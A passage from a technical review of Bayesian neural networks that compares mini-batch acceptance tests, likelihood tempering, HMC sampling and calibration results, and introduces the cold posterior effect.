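| Normal | SA-SGLD | 0.193 | 95.25% | 5.76% |
| Horseshoe | SGLD | 0.086 | 98.03% | 3.64% |
| Horseshoe | SA-SGLD | 0.080 | 98.12% | 3.49% |

The adaptive steps made no difference with the normal prior. They brought a small improvement with the horseshoe prior, but the ECE values overlap within their margins of error. Changing the prior had a much larger effect than changing the sampler. However, the adaptive sampler still worked at an average step size of 0.5, where plain SGLD became unstable.

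The ECE values also show that some of SGLD's predictions were underconfident. Overconfidence can contribute at most the classifier's error rate to ECE, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. With the normal prior, SGLD had an error rate of 4.77% but an ECE of 5.72%, so underconfident predictions account for at least 0.95 points. With the horseshoe prior, they account for at least 1.67 of the 3.64 points. Mini-batch noise that widens the distribution would produce this pattern, but so would an exact posterior under an unsuitable prior. The experiment did not include an accurate reference sampler to distinguish these two causes.

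## Can the mini-batch size be used to correct overconfidence?

The mini-batch size can only partly correct overconfidence. Treating the training set as smaller than it is makes the posterior wider and its predictions less confident. *Data Subsampling for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Kawasaki and Holzmann, 2022) proposed using the mini-batch size to control this effective training set size. Its sampler keeps the Metropolis-Hastings test that SGLD skips, and corrects the test for mini-batch noise. In theory, though, tempering the likelihood gives the same posterior without requiring mini-batches, and the published tests use very small networks.

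### How noise biases the acceptance test

Let $\Delta$ be the true increase in the loss $U$ when a sampler moves from $w$ to $w'$. If proposals are symmetric, the exact test accepts the move with probability $\min(1, e^{-\Delta})$. A mini-batch gives only an estimate $d$, which equals $\Delta$ plus noise with variance $s^2$.

The noise doesn't average out because the acceptance probability isn't linear in $\Delta$. For a move that makes the fit worse, underestimating $\Delta$ raises the probability more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For a move that improves the fit, the probability is already 1, so noise can only lower it. Both effects favour the setting that fits worse.

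Suppose setting B has a loss 1 higher than setting A, and the noise has a standard deviation of $s = 2$.

| Test | Accepts A to B | Accepts B to A | Visits to B per visit to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.368 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Noisy loss, uncorrected | 0.490 | 0.816 | 0.60 |
| Noisy loss, with penalty | 0.180 | 0.490 | 0.37 |

The uncorrected test visits B far too often, roughly as if the posterior temperature were 2. The last row uses a correction from physics.

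### The penalty method

Ceperley and Dewing, in *The Penalty Method for Random Walks with Uncertain Energies*, published the correction in 1999. They wanted to simulate moving atomic nuclei whose energy comes from a separate quantum simulation, which gives only a noisy estimate. If the noise is normal with known variance $s^2$, the sampler should accept with probability

$$a(d) = \min\bigl(1,\; e^{-d - s^2/2}\bigr).$$

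To see why this works, average $a(d)$ over the noise. The sampler always accepts when $d < -s^2/2$, which happens with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/s - s/2)$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Integrating the exponential over the remaining values of $d$ gives the second term:

$$A(\Delta) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{s} - \frac{s}{2}\right) + e^{-\Delta}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s} - \frac{s}{2}\right).$$

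Replacing $\Delta$ with $-\Delta$ and multiplying by $e^{-\Delta}$ gives the same expression, so $A(\Delta) = e^{-\Delta}A(-\Delta)$. The exact test also satisfies this condition, called detailed balance. The sampler therefore targets the exact posterior however large the noise is.

The penalty lowers the acceptance rate. For a move that leaves the loss unchanged, which a noise-free test would always accept, the average acceptance rate at noise level $s$ is $A(0) = 2\Phi(-s/2)$, or 0.62 at $s = 1$, 0.32 at $s = 2$ and 0.05 at $s = 4$. Reducing the noise takes compute, so some noise is worth tolerating. In a test problem with two separate peaks, Ceperley and Dewing found that the best noise level was typically between $s = 1$ and $s = 3$. In a simulation of molecular hydrogen, *The Coupled Electronic-Ionic Monte Carlo Simulation Method* reports an acceptance rate of 0.52 with the penalty,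 compared with 0.71 if the rejections caused by noise are counted as acceptances.

The proof assumes that the variance is known and the noise is normal. In practice the sampler estimates the variance, $s^2$, from $M$ separate estimates of the loss difference. Ceperley and Dewing showed that this requires an additional penalty, approximately $s^4/(4M)$ when $s^2$ is small compared with $M$, and they recommend keeping $s^2$ below about $0.1M$. They also showed that no penalty of this form exists if the noise has a long tail. Mini-batch noise can have a long tail because a few examples, such as mislabelled images, may account for most of the change in loss. Bardenet, Doucet and Holmes (2015), in *On Markov chain Monte Carlo methods for tall data*, warn that subsampling noise can be arbitrarily far from normal.

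### The algorithm for neural networks

Kawasaki and Holzmann apply the penalty to the weights of a network. For each proposed move from $w$ to $w'$, the sampler:

1. draws $M$ mini-batches of $n$ examples and computes the loss difference $d_j$ on each;
2. averages the differences to get $d$ and estimates the variance of that average as $s^2 = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_j (d_j - d)^2$;
3. accepts the move with probability $\min(1, e^{-d - s^2/2})$, and otherwise stays at $w$ and counts it again.

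For example, if five mini-batches give differences of 1.2, −0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.5, then $d = 0.2$ and $s^2 = 0.101$. The acceptance probability is 0.78 with the penalty and 0.82 without it.

The proposals can come from a random walk, Langevin dynamics or HMC, with the Hastings correction if they are asymmetric. The step size then affects how often the sampler accepts proposals, but not the distribution it targets. SGLD lacks this guarantee, and its results were very sensitive to the step size in Kawasaki and Holzmann's regression tests.

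The algorithm leaves out the extra penalty needed when the variance is estimated, which matters when $M$ is small. With $M = 5$, Ceperley and Dewing's rule requires $s^2$ to be below about 0.5. If the true variance is 4, the factor $e^{-s^2/2}$ should be 0.135, but it averages 0.25 when the variance is estimated from five mini-batches. The penalty is then too weak, so the samples stay somewhat too widely spread.

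### Two different uses of mini-batches

The loss on a mini-batch $B$ needs a weight that determines how many examples the posterior counts as evidence:

$$U_a(w) = -\log p(w) - \frac{a}{n}\sum_{i \in B}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

With $a = N$, the mini-batch represents the whole training set, and the penalty method samples from the full-data posterior. With $a = n$, it samples from a different posterior, which gives the data the weight of only $n$ examples. Kawasaki and Holzmann use $a = n$ to reduce overconfidence.

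For example, if the mean of a normal distribution is estimated with a flat prior from 2,000 data points, its posterior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{2000} = 0.022$ noise standard deviations. Counting only 10 of those points gives $1/\sqrt{10} = 0.316$, which is 14 times as large.

The two uses also require very different amounts of computation. Suppose each test uses five mini-batches of ten points, and each proposal moves the mean by one posterior standard deviation. The variance of $d$ is $a^2 (w'-w)^2/(nM)$.

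| Examples counted | Noise $s$ | Acceptance rate at equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6.3 | 0.0016 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

For the full-data posterior, lowering $s$ to 1 without shortening the step takes all 2,000 data points in the dataset for each test. Seita, Pan and colleagues (2016) point out in *An Efficient Minibatch Acceptance Test for Metropolis-Hastings* that this limit applies whichever test is used, because a small subset doesn't contain enough information to locate such a narrow posterior. Making the steps 6.3 times shorter would also give $s = 1$, but a random walk would then need about 40 times as many steps.

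The first use works on a small problem. In *Sous-échantillonnage de données pour les réseaux de neurones bayésiens*, Kawasaki, Holzmann and Adu-Gyamfi (2024) fitted a straight line using mini-batches of two points. The sampled predictions matched the known exact solution with the penalty, but not with the uncorrected test.

### Is it different from tempering the likelihood?

Kawasaki and Holzmann say that their second posterior differs from one obtained by tempering the likelihood. Averaging $U_n$ over all possible mini-batches of a fixed training set gives

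$$-\log p(w) - \frac{n}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w),$$

which is the loss for a posterior whose likelihood is raised to the power $n/N$. The prior keeps its full strength. In the example above, the exponent is $10/2000 = 0.005$, a likelihood temperature of 200. With normal noise of known variance, the penalty method samples exactly this tempered posterior.

Kawasaki and Holzmann argue that their posterior differs from the tempered one because they define it through the expected loss over new data from the true distribution, not the loss on one training set. For the normal mean, such a posterior would be centred on the true mean, whereas the tempered one is centred on the average of the 2,000 training points. These centres typically differ by about 0.022, which is small compared with the posterior's width of 0.316. Even this difference requires fresh data at every step, but their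 mini-batches come from the training set. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest that it partly explains why their network fits the training data better than the test data.

Their samples did differ from those of the tempered posterior, but this could be due to the sampler's errors rather than to its finding a better distribution. A chain that rejects most moves may stay near its starting point, and the variance estimate may be poor. Reusing a fixed set of mini-batches would also cause an error, because $d$ would no longer be random and there would be no noise to correct. Whenever $s^2/2$ is larger than $|d|$, the sampler would then accept the move with probability $e^{-d-s^2/2}$ and the reverse move with probability $e^{d-s^2/2}$. The ratio of these is $e^{-2d}$ instead of $e^{-d}$, which is equivalent to halving the temperature.

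Li and Wong (2017) support the link with tempering in *Mini-batch Tempered MCMC*. Without using a penalty, they multiply the mini-batch's average log-likelihood difference by a number much smaller than the mini-batch size. The noise then becomes negligible as the dataset grows, and the samples follow a tempered posterior. In one test with a million observations and mini-batches of 1,000, the data had about as much weight as 32 observations. Their sampler accurately estimated the relative weight of two equally probable peaks, while SGLD and stochastic-gradient HMC each stayed in one peak.

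### What the experiments show

In the 2022 version, a network with 419 weights predicted the position of a simulated double pendulum, a chaotic system, from five earlier positions. The first 2,992 points in time were used for training and the next 6,983 for testing. The NLL can be negative here because the network predicts densities, and lower is still better. The coverage error is the gap between 68.2% and the share of true values that fall within one standard deviation of the prediction.

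| Method | Examples counted | Training NLL | Test NLL | Test coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-data posterior | 2,992 | −5.36 | −4.11 | 7.1% ± 0.3% |
| Tempered likelihood | 60 | −2.05 | −1.96 | 3.9% ± 1.1% |
| Mini-batch test, no penalty | 60 | −1.74 | −1.68 | 1.7% ± 1.6% |
| SGLD, fixed step size | 60 | −2.48 | −2.35 | 4.8% ± 0.8% |
| Penalty method | 60 | −4.83 | −3.91 | 0.4% ± 2.3% |

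The penalty method has the smallest coverage error, 0.4%, but the evidence for better calibration is weak. Kawasaki and Holzmann chose the mini-batch size of 60 by hand to optimise coverage on the test data, so this error doesn't measure performance on unseen data. The full-data posterior also has a better test NLL than the penalty method. The penalty method's training NLL is far lower than that of the tempered likelihood, although the two should have the same target.

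The method also saved no computation in this test. It used 100 mini-batches of 60 for each proposal, or 6,000 likelihood evaluations, about twice as many as the full training set requires. With a fixed dataset, larger mini-batches improved the test NLL but left fewer mini-batches for estimating the noise, so the acceptance rate fell rapidly. Coverage did not change steadily with mini-batch size, which makes the mini-batch size harder to tune.

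A 2024 revision, with Lawrence Adu-Gyamfi as a third author, reports two further experiments. The first is a regression on 2,000 synthetic points with five mini-batches of 5 or 10 points, so each test evaluates only 25 or 50 points. The researchers again found that the penalty method gave qualitatively different predictions from a tempered likelihood at the same mini-batch size. Five mini-batches give a poor variance estimate, as shown above, so this isn't strong evidence of a different target.

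The second test used a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons to classify MNIST digits. To produce an overconfident model, the researchers made only the last layer, with about 210 weights, random. Reliability diagrams showed less overconfidence when the posterior was computed as if there were fewer examples, and accuracy hardly changed (93.2% against 93.6%). There was little overconfidence to remove, because it cannot exceed the error rate, which was about 6.5%.

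This test shows that the mini-batch size can compensate for a deliberately narrowed posterior. It doesn't show whether a posterior over all the weights would need such a correction, because the wider last-layer distribution may be replacing the missing uncertainty in the earlier layer. The network is also tiny for image classification, and neither version includes a large-scale test. The French paper adds only small synthetic regressions.

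*Uncertainty in AI-driven Monte Carlo simulations* (2025) applies the penalty outside Bayesian neural networks, to physics simulations in which an ensemble of neural networks estimates the energy. For Bayesian neural networks, *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2025) drops the acceptance test instead. Its sampler uses only one mini-batch per step and goes forwards and then backwards through the mini-batches, which makes its bias fall with the square of the step size.

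### Other mini-batch acceptance tests

In 2014, Korattikara, Chen and Welling proposed Austerity MH, which draws more data until a statistical test indicates with enough confidence that the full dataset would give the same accept-or-reject decision. Bardenet and colleagues ran it on 100,000 simulated points. With normally distributed data, the posterior was centred correctly but slightly too wide, which they attribute to small subsamples. With a skewed distribution, half of the iterations used less than 4% of the data, but the samples were badly wrong because small subsamples missed rare, extreme values.

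Bardenet and colleagues' confidence sampler instead uses bounds on the error that hold without assuming normal noise. The basic version needed nearly the whole dataset at each iteration. A later version approximates the log-likelihood with a quadratic function and uses far less data, but it works well only when the posterior is close to normal.

Seita and colleagues use mini-batch noise as part of the randomness in the accept-or-reject decision. They start from the Barker test, which accepts a move with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$. This is equivalent to drawing a random number from a logistic distribution and accepting the move if the number exceeds $\Delta$. Normally distributed mini-batch noise can supply part of this random number, and the sampler adds the rest. The method requires $s^2$ to be below 1 and enlarges the mini-batch until it is. When a move leaves the loss unchanged, the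 method accepts it half of the time, compared with 62% for the penalty method at $s = 1$.

They compared the tests on a logistic regression model that separates images of the digits 1 and 7. The table gives the average number of examples used per test.

| Method | 13,000 training images | 100,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Seita and colleagues | 125 | 217 |
| Austerity MH | 974 | 1,098 |
| Austerity MH, conservative version | 1,924 | 2,796 |
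| Confidence sampler | 10,783 | 14,977 |

The second and fourth rows leave out the scan of the full dataset that these methods also needed at every step. The savings depended on a temperature of 100, which gave the data only as much weight in the tempered posterior as 130 or 1,000 images would normally have. The larger dataset also required smaller steps. These tests measured accuracy and data use but did not measure calibration.

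Exact tests that use subsamples exist for simpler models. *Metropolis–Hastings with Scalable Subsampling* (2024) proves that its algorithm targets the true posterior, and tests it on logistic, probit and Poisson regression. A related family of samplers can use single data points without bias if a bound on each point's influence is available. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (October 2026) reported that no usable bound was known for Bayesian neural networks, and that computing one numerically would take at least as much computation as a pass through the full dataset. Its mini-batch sampler is therefore somewhat biased, but the bias had a limited effect on predictions in small networks.

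### Choosing how much evidence to count

If counting fewer examples is equivalent to tempering the likelihood, the remaining problem is to choose the exponent, $\eta = n/N$. In a well-specified model the right value is 1. When estimating the mean of a normal distribution, for example, counting 10 points instead of 2,000 makes the interval for the mean 14 times wider than it should be. If the model is wrong, a smaller exponent may help. If a dataset contains every image twice, for instance, $\eta = 0.5$ removes the double counting exactly.

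Discounting evidence does not correct every kind of overconfidence. In the earlier example of a regression model that assumes too little noise, the 95% intervals contained only 38% of new measurements. Discounting the evidence to the equivalent of 10 examples raises this to 39%, and discounting it to a single example raises it to only 51%. The exponent increases uncertainty about the weights but does not correct the assumed noise.

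Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed that a wrong model can mislead Bayesian inference even in simple linear regression, and that more data does not always help. Their method, Safe Bayes, learns $\eta$ from the training data. For each candidate value, it goes through the examples in order and measures how well models drawn from the tempered posterior given the earlier examples predict the next one. It selects the $\eta$ with the lowest total loss.

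Safe Bayes averages the losses of the individual models instead of measuring the loss of their averaged prediction. An average of many poor models can predict well, so its loss could hide the fact that none of them is close to the truth. If the models drawn from the standard posterior keep disagreeing, Safe Bayes tends to select a small $\eta$. Grünwald and van Ommen describe the results on their data as encouraging.

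Kawasaki and Holzmann call their tempered comparison a Safe Bayes approach, but they set the exponent to 60/2,992 to match the mini-batch size instead of learning it. A fairer comparison would choose both the exponent and the mini-batch size on held-out data and then measure calibration on a separate test set. The full Safe Bayes procedure would take a lot of computation for a neural network, because it needs new posterior samples for each candidate exponent $\eta$ as the examples accumulate.

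## Are predictions calibrated when the posterior is sampled as accurately as possible?

Predictions are not exactly calibrated, and the remaining error is mostly underconfidence. Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior of an image classifier with full-data Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). The averaged predictions were more accurate than those of an ordinarily trained network, but less confident than their accuracy warranted. In small regression networks, careful sampling has mostly produced intervals that are slightly too wide, though results on some very small datasets show overconfidence.

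### What accurate sampling cost

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* describes HMC runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The image classifier was a 20-layer ResNet, and the posterior temperature was 1. To give the network a clear likelihood, the researchers replaced batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one training image depend on other images, and left out random alterations of the training images. They also replaced ReLU units with a smooth function, which raised HMC's acceptance rate.

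The trajectory length is based on a simple case in which a weight has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\alpha$. The simulated particle then swings back and forth with period $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, its position depends only on its initial momentum, which is drawn at random for each trajectory, so the new sample is independent of the old one. The researchers therefore used a trajectory length of $\pi\alpha/2$, setting $\alpha$ to the prior's standard deviation. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, this gives 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample, each requiring a pass through the data.

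They spread the work over 512 of Google's Tensor Processing Units, using 40,960 of the 50,000 training images so that each processor held 80. On CIFAR-10 they ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. In total this took about 61 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for ordinary training and 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50 networks. One sample took about an hour.

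Larger steps would have required less computation. In short test runs without the accept-or-reject step, raising the step size from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 22% but raised the NLL only from 0.331 to 0.341. At $5 \times 10^{-4}$, the NLL rose to 0.895. Moderate simulation errors therefore did little harm to the predictions, even where HMC would have rejected most proposals.

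### Did the chains converge?

The researchers compared the chains with the $\hat R$ statistic. For $M$ chains of $N$ samples each, let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $B/N$ the variance of the chains' averages. Then

$$\hat R = \frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{\hat\sigma_+^2}{W} - \frac{N-1}{MN}, \qquad \hat\sigma_+^2 = \frac{N-1}{N}W + \frac{B}{N}.$$

If all the chains sample the same distribution, $\hat R$ is close to 1. With three chains of 240 samples, a value of 1.1 means that the variance of the chains' averages is about 8% of the variance within a chain.

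About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB had an $\hat R$ below 1.1. Most individual weights did too, but some had a very large $\hat R$, so the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space. This is less of a problem for predictions, because a chain can stay within one set of the equivalent copies described earlier and still produce the full range of predictions.

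The test can't detect a region of the posterior that none of the chains found, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that such a region could hold most of the posterior probability. The chains' predictions also differed. One chain chose the same class as the average of the other two on 94.0% of CIFAR-10 test images, and on average 7.4% of the probability would have had to move between classes to make the two predictions match. As described earlier, Sharma and colleagues found that the chains disagree more than their limited number of samples would explain.

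Incomplete exploration probably doesn't explain the underconfidence, though. Adding networks that disagree with those already in the average makes the averaged predictions less confident, so a more complete sample of the posterior would probably lower their confidence further.

### Accuracy improved more clearly than calibration

HMC had the best accuracy and NLL on all three classification datasets. SGD had the worst ECE on each dataset, and the other methods had similar ECEs. Variational inference was particularly well calibrated on CIFAR-100. The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. Its last column describes the calibration curves, and the distance is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to match HMC's predictions.

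| Method | Accuracy | Same class as HMC | Distance from HMC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 | Underconfident |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 91.54% | 0.110 | Underconfident, slightly more than HMC |
| Cyclical, preconditioned SGHMC | 87.46% | 90.96% | 0.111 | Underconfident, slightly less than HMC |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 | Nearly calibrated, somewhat underconfident |
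| Variational inference | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 | Nearly calibrated, somewhat underconfident |
| SGD, one network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 | Very overconfident |

The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

HMC's expected calibration error (ECE) is reported only in plots. An earlier draft of *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* plots it at roughly 0.04 to 0.06 for one to three chains on CIFAR-10. If HMC was underconfident at every confidence level, an ECE of 0.05 with an accuracy of 90% would mean an average confidence of about 85%.

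The deep ensemble and variational inference were better calibrated than HMC, although SGLD's predictions were closer to HMC's than theirs were. A method can therefore be better calibrated because it approximates the posterior less accurately. Predictions averaged over the exact posterior would be calibrated if the model's assumptions held, so HMC's underconfidence suggests that the prior or the likelihood doesn't describe CIFAR-10 well. In line with this, colder posteriors slightly improved ECE on IMDB, though accuracy and NLL were best at a temperature of 1. These results are all for ordinary test data, and HMC lost its advantage on corrupted images.

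### Overconfident networks in a cautious average

The individual networks that HMC sampled were often very confident. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that this comes from the prior. A wide prior over weights favours networks with large scores, which amounts to assuming that the right classifier is highly confident. The network is flexible enough to fit the training images with large scores, so the data are consistent with this assumption. Most of the posterior probability then belongs to very confident networks.

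The average prediction of several sampled networks can have moderate confidence even when each network is highly confident. Suppose each of 100 sampled networks gives one class a probability of nearly 1, and 70 of them choose "cat" for an image. The averaged probability of "cat" is about 0.70. The average is calibrated if the share of networks that choose a class matches how often that class is correct.

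For eight test images, the researchers plotted the probability that each of 100 successive samples gave to the true class. For some images it stayed near 1. For others it took values near 0, near 1 and in between. These plots illustrate the explanation but don't test it, because eight images are too few to check whether the shares match the true frequencies.

In the earlier one-weight example, a wide prior made the exact average overconfident because nearly all the plausible weights favoured the same class. A deep network can fit the training images in many ways that give different predictions on new images, and averaging those predictions lowers the confidence. The effect of a wide prior therefore depends on whether the sampled networks make the same errors.

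### The prior's scale and family made little difference

The same reasoning would explain why the width of the prior mattered little. Once most of the sampled networks give probabilities near 0 or 1, a wider prior can hardly make them more confident. On CIFAR-10 and IMDB, the researchers varied the prior variance and drew 40 samples from one chain at each setting. A very small variance reduced performance because it restricted the weights too much, while a large one did less harm. Every setting they tried outperformed SGD.

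They also compared three families of prior on IMDB, with 80 samples from one chain for each.

| Prior | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.6% | 0.029 | 0.311 |
| Mixture of two normals | 86.3% | 0.025 | 0.317 |
| Logistic | 86.9% | 0.024 | 0.304 |

The logistic prior, which allows more large weights, was slightly better on all three scores. The differences are small, and each row comes from a single short chain. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture affects which functions are plausible more than the prior over weights does. For most weights, the posterior spread was also close to the prior spread, so the data provide little information about any one weight by itself.

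### What a 95% credible interval guarantees

In regression, a 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that such intervals do not in general contain a fixed true value in 95% of repeated experiments, and that existing guarantees typically require a very large amount of data.

How often an exact posterior's 95% interval contains the true value can depend on what that value is. Suppose the prior for an unknown mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single measurement $y$ has noise of variance 1. The posterior is centred on $y/2$ with variance 1/2, so the 95% interval is $y/2 \pm 1.39$. If the true mean is 0, the interval contains it in 99.4% of repeated experiments. This falls to 78% if the true mean is 2 and 41% if it is 3. The average over true means drawn from the prior is exactly 95%. The interval's width is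 always the same, but it misses means far from zero more often because the prior pulls its centre towards zero.

*The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* (2023), a theoretical study of a sampler for neural networks, warns that their posterior may also be narrow but centred in the wrong place. It proves that enlarging the credible region by a large enough constant factor gives valid coverage for a fixed class of regression functions. In the example above, making the interval 1.5 times as wide raises coverage at a true mean of 3 from 41% to 88%, but the interval is then wider than necessary when the true mean is near 0.

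### HMC on small regression problems

Izmailov and colleagues also tested HMC on five small public datasets, predicting quantities such as the strength of concrete. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units and predicted a mean and a standard deviation. They ran a single chain of 90 samples after a short warm-up and repeated the test on 20 random splits of each dataset. HMC usually had lower errors and better NLL than SGD, SGLD and three approximate Bayesian methods. On the Boston house-price data, HMC had slightly higher error than two of the approximate methods but much better NLL. They did not report how often the intervals contained the true values, so we can't tell from these results whether the intervals were too narrow or too wide.

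In a synthetic test that does show the intervals, the researchers generated 120 data points from a network whose weights came from the same prior they used for inference, so the model's assumptions were correct. Two HMC chains gave almost identical predictions, with little uncertainty near the data and much more away from it. The true function stayed within three standard deviations of the predicted mean for both chains. A band that wide should nearly always contain the truth, so this test would reveal severe overconfidence but not moderate overconfidence.

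Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) found in *Connecting the Dots* that accurate sampling can be difficult even for very small networks, with two hidden layers of 16 units. They used the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that chooses its own trajectory lengths, with up to 12 chains of 8,000 samples. When the networks used ReLU units, chains often got stuck near their starting points. Standard HMC with fixed settings produced chains that beat a linear model in only 1% of the experiments.

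For the chains that beat the straight-line model, averaging the samples gave good predictions even when individual samples were poor. On the concrete data, a single sampled network had a root mean squared error of 0.554, compared with 0.317 for a trained network and 0.282 for a deep ensemble, but averaging all the samples gave 0.258. On CIFAR-10, the average was also much better than the individual samples. However, the researchers left out the chains that did worse than the straight-line model. Choosing chains by their fit changes the distribution they represent, so the remaining samples may not follow the posterior exactly.

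### Microcanonical Langevin ensembles

*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) proposed a faster method called MILE. It trains a deep ensemble, usually of 12 networks, and then starts one chain from each. The chains use the microcanonical dynamics described earlier, but with gradients from the full dataset. The sampler adjusts its step size during warm-up to keep the energy error small, instead of using an accept-or-reject test. Each chain takes 60,000 steps with two gradients per step. In the paper's scaling tests, NUTS needed about nine times as many gradients as MILE.

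The experiments compared MILE with a deep ensemble and with NUTS chains that also started from trained networks. The calibration error is the root mean squared gap between the stated and observed coverage of intervals at the 50%, 75%, 90% and 95% levels. A higher log predictive density is better.

| Dataset (rows) | Log density: ensemble | NUTS | MILE | Calibration error: ensemble | NUTS | MILE |
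|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil (1,503) | 0.024 | 0.558 | 0.612 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Bike sharing (17,379) | 0.390 | 0.625 | 0.645 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Concrete (1,030) | −0.072 | 0.301 | 0.336 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| Energy (768) | 1.227 | 2.072 | 2.300 | 0.215 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| Protein (45,730) | −1.024 | −0.760 | −0.750 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Yacht (308) | 1.623 | 2.674 | 2.859 | 0.253 | 0.188 | 0.133 |

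Sampling improved the log predictive density on all six datasets, but it clearly reduced calibration error only on bike sharing, energy and yacht. On protein, the largest dataset, log predictive density improved by about 0.27 while calibration error stayed the same. This gain must come from something other than better average coverage, such as smaller errors or interval widths that better match the difficulty of each input.

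Some of the measured calibration error is due to chance. With a fifth of the rows held out, the yacht test set has about 62 points, and a perfectly calibrated model would typically have a measured calibration error of about 0.05 on it. For energy the corresponding error is about 0.03, so the NUTS result of 0.032 is consistent with perfect calibration. For bike sharing it is below 0.01, so chance does not explain the error of 0.08.

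The calibration error doesn't show whether predictions are overconfident or underconfident, so Sommer and colleagues also plotted the coverage. They judged both samplers to be slightly underconfident, with intervals a little too wide. The deep ensemble's intervals were too wide on the bike sharing data and too narrow on the protein data.

A further test suggests that MILE can also be overconfident. It had a better NLL than another recent sampler on five of seven small classification datasets. On the sonar data, which has 207 rows and two classes, MILE was right 77.9% of the time but had an NLL of 0.979. A calibrated or underconfident two-class classifier can't have an NLL above 0.693, the score for always predicting 50%, so at least some of MILE's sonar predictions were overconfident. The cause could be the sampler or the posterior itself, since a prior that is too wide for such a small dataset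 would also make predictions overconfident.

MILE is also not an exact sampler. Its measure of how well each chain mixes was better than that of NUTS but remained above the usual thresholds of 1.01 and 1.1. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling now takes about as much computation as optimisation-based methods, but they list sufficient exploration of the posterior as an unsolved problem. MILE's timings support the claim about computation for small networks. On the protein data, MILE took 12 minutes to train the ensemble and 20 minutes to sample, while NUTS took 153 minutes.

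### Coverage over many training sets

Staber and Da Veiga (2022) measured coverage more directly in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*. They created 500 independent training sets for each of four artificial problems, fitted networks to each set and counted how often 95% intervals contained new values. In the first problem, the target was a sum of two waves plus noise, the network had 10,401 weights, and the test inputs came from the same range as the training inputs. They tried ten step sizes for each method that uses one.

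| Method | Coverage at the step size closest to 95% | Coverage at the step size with the most accurate mean |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 97% | 71% |
| SGHMC | 99% | 99% |
| SGLD with cycles of 10 steps | 95% | 66% |
| SGHMC with cycles of 1,000 steps | 94% | 93% |
| Deep ensemble | 95% | 88% |
| Dropout, 10% of units | 83% | 83% |
| SWAG | 20% | 3% |

SWAG fits a normal distribution to weights that SGD visits late in training, and its intervals were far too narrow. Intervals from a Laplace approximation were too wide, covering 99% of new values. For SGLD, changing only the step size could take the intervals from far too narrow to slightly too wide. Choosing the step size for accuracy did not give good coverage.

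Staber and Da Veiga used HMC only as a reference, running three chains of 200 iterations per training set, and did not report its coverage. For a given method, the settings whose predictions were closest to HMC's typically had the best coverage. This is indirect evidence that HMC's intervals are reasonable, but it is weak because SWAG's predictions were also among the closest to HMC's. The other three problems include test inputs outside the range of the training data, where the 95% target was harder to reach with most methods.

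Coverage is usually measured with a single training set, which can be misleading. For SGLD, coverage varied widely across the 500 training sets and was often close to 95% by luck, even at a setting where the average was far below that. Staber and Da Veiga recommend resampling the training data to estimate this variation when new datasets aren't available. The coverage results for MILE and NUTS are averages over three random splits of each dataset, so they may not show how much the intervals would change with new data.

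## Why do colder posteriors often predict better?

Cooling improves predictions when the networks in a Bayesian average come from too wide a distribution. Researchers have proposed that the extra width comes from random alterations of the training images, unusually clean labels, unsuitable priors, or approximations that overstate how much the predictions vary. Each explanation has some experimental support, but none explains every case.

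### The original experiments

Wenzel and colleagues named this pattern the cold posterior effect in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They sampled the weights of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on IMDB film reviews, using mini-batch Langevin dynamics with momentum, preconditioning and cyclical step sizes. Each cycle contributed one network, so they averaged predictions over 27 networks for CIFAR-10 and 7 for IMDB.

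On CIFAR-10, accuracy and negative log-likelihood (NLL) improved clearly at temperatures below about 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the average beat a single network trained with SGD, which had a test accuracy of 92.22%. At T = 1 the average did worse than that network. On IMDB the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also lowered the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) on both tasks, though ECE doesn't show whether the predictions at T = 1 were overconfident or underconfident.

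Other researchers had already been sampling cold posteriors, sometimes by accident. Wenzel and colleagues found that the original code for Zhang and colleagues' cyclical sampler unintentionally ran at $T = 1/\sqrt{50000}$, or about 0.0045. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which a Bayesian deep network performed well at $T = 1$.

### What cooling does to the evidence

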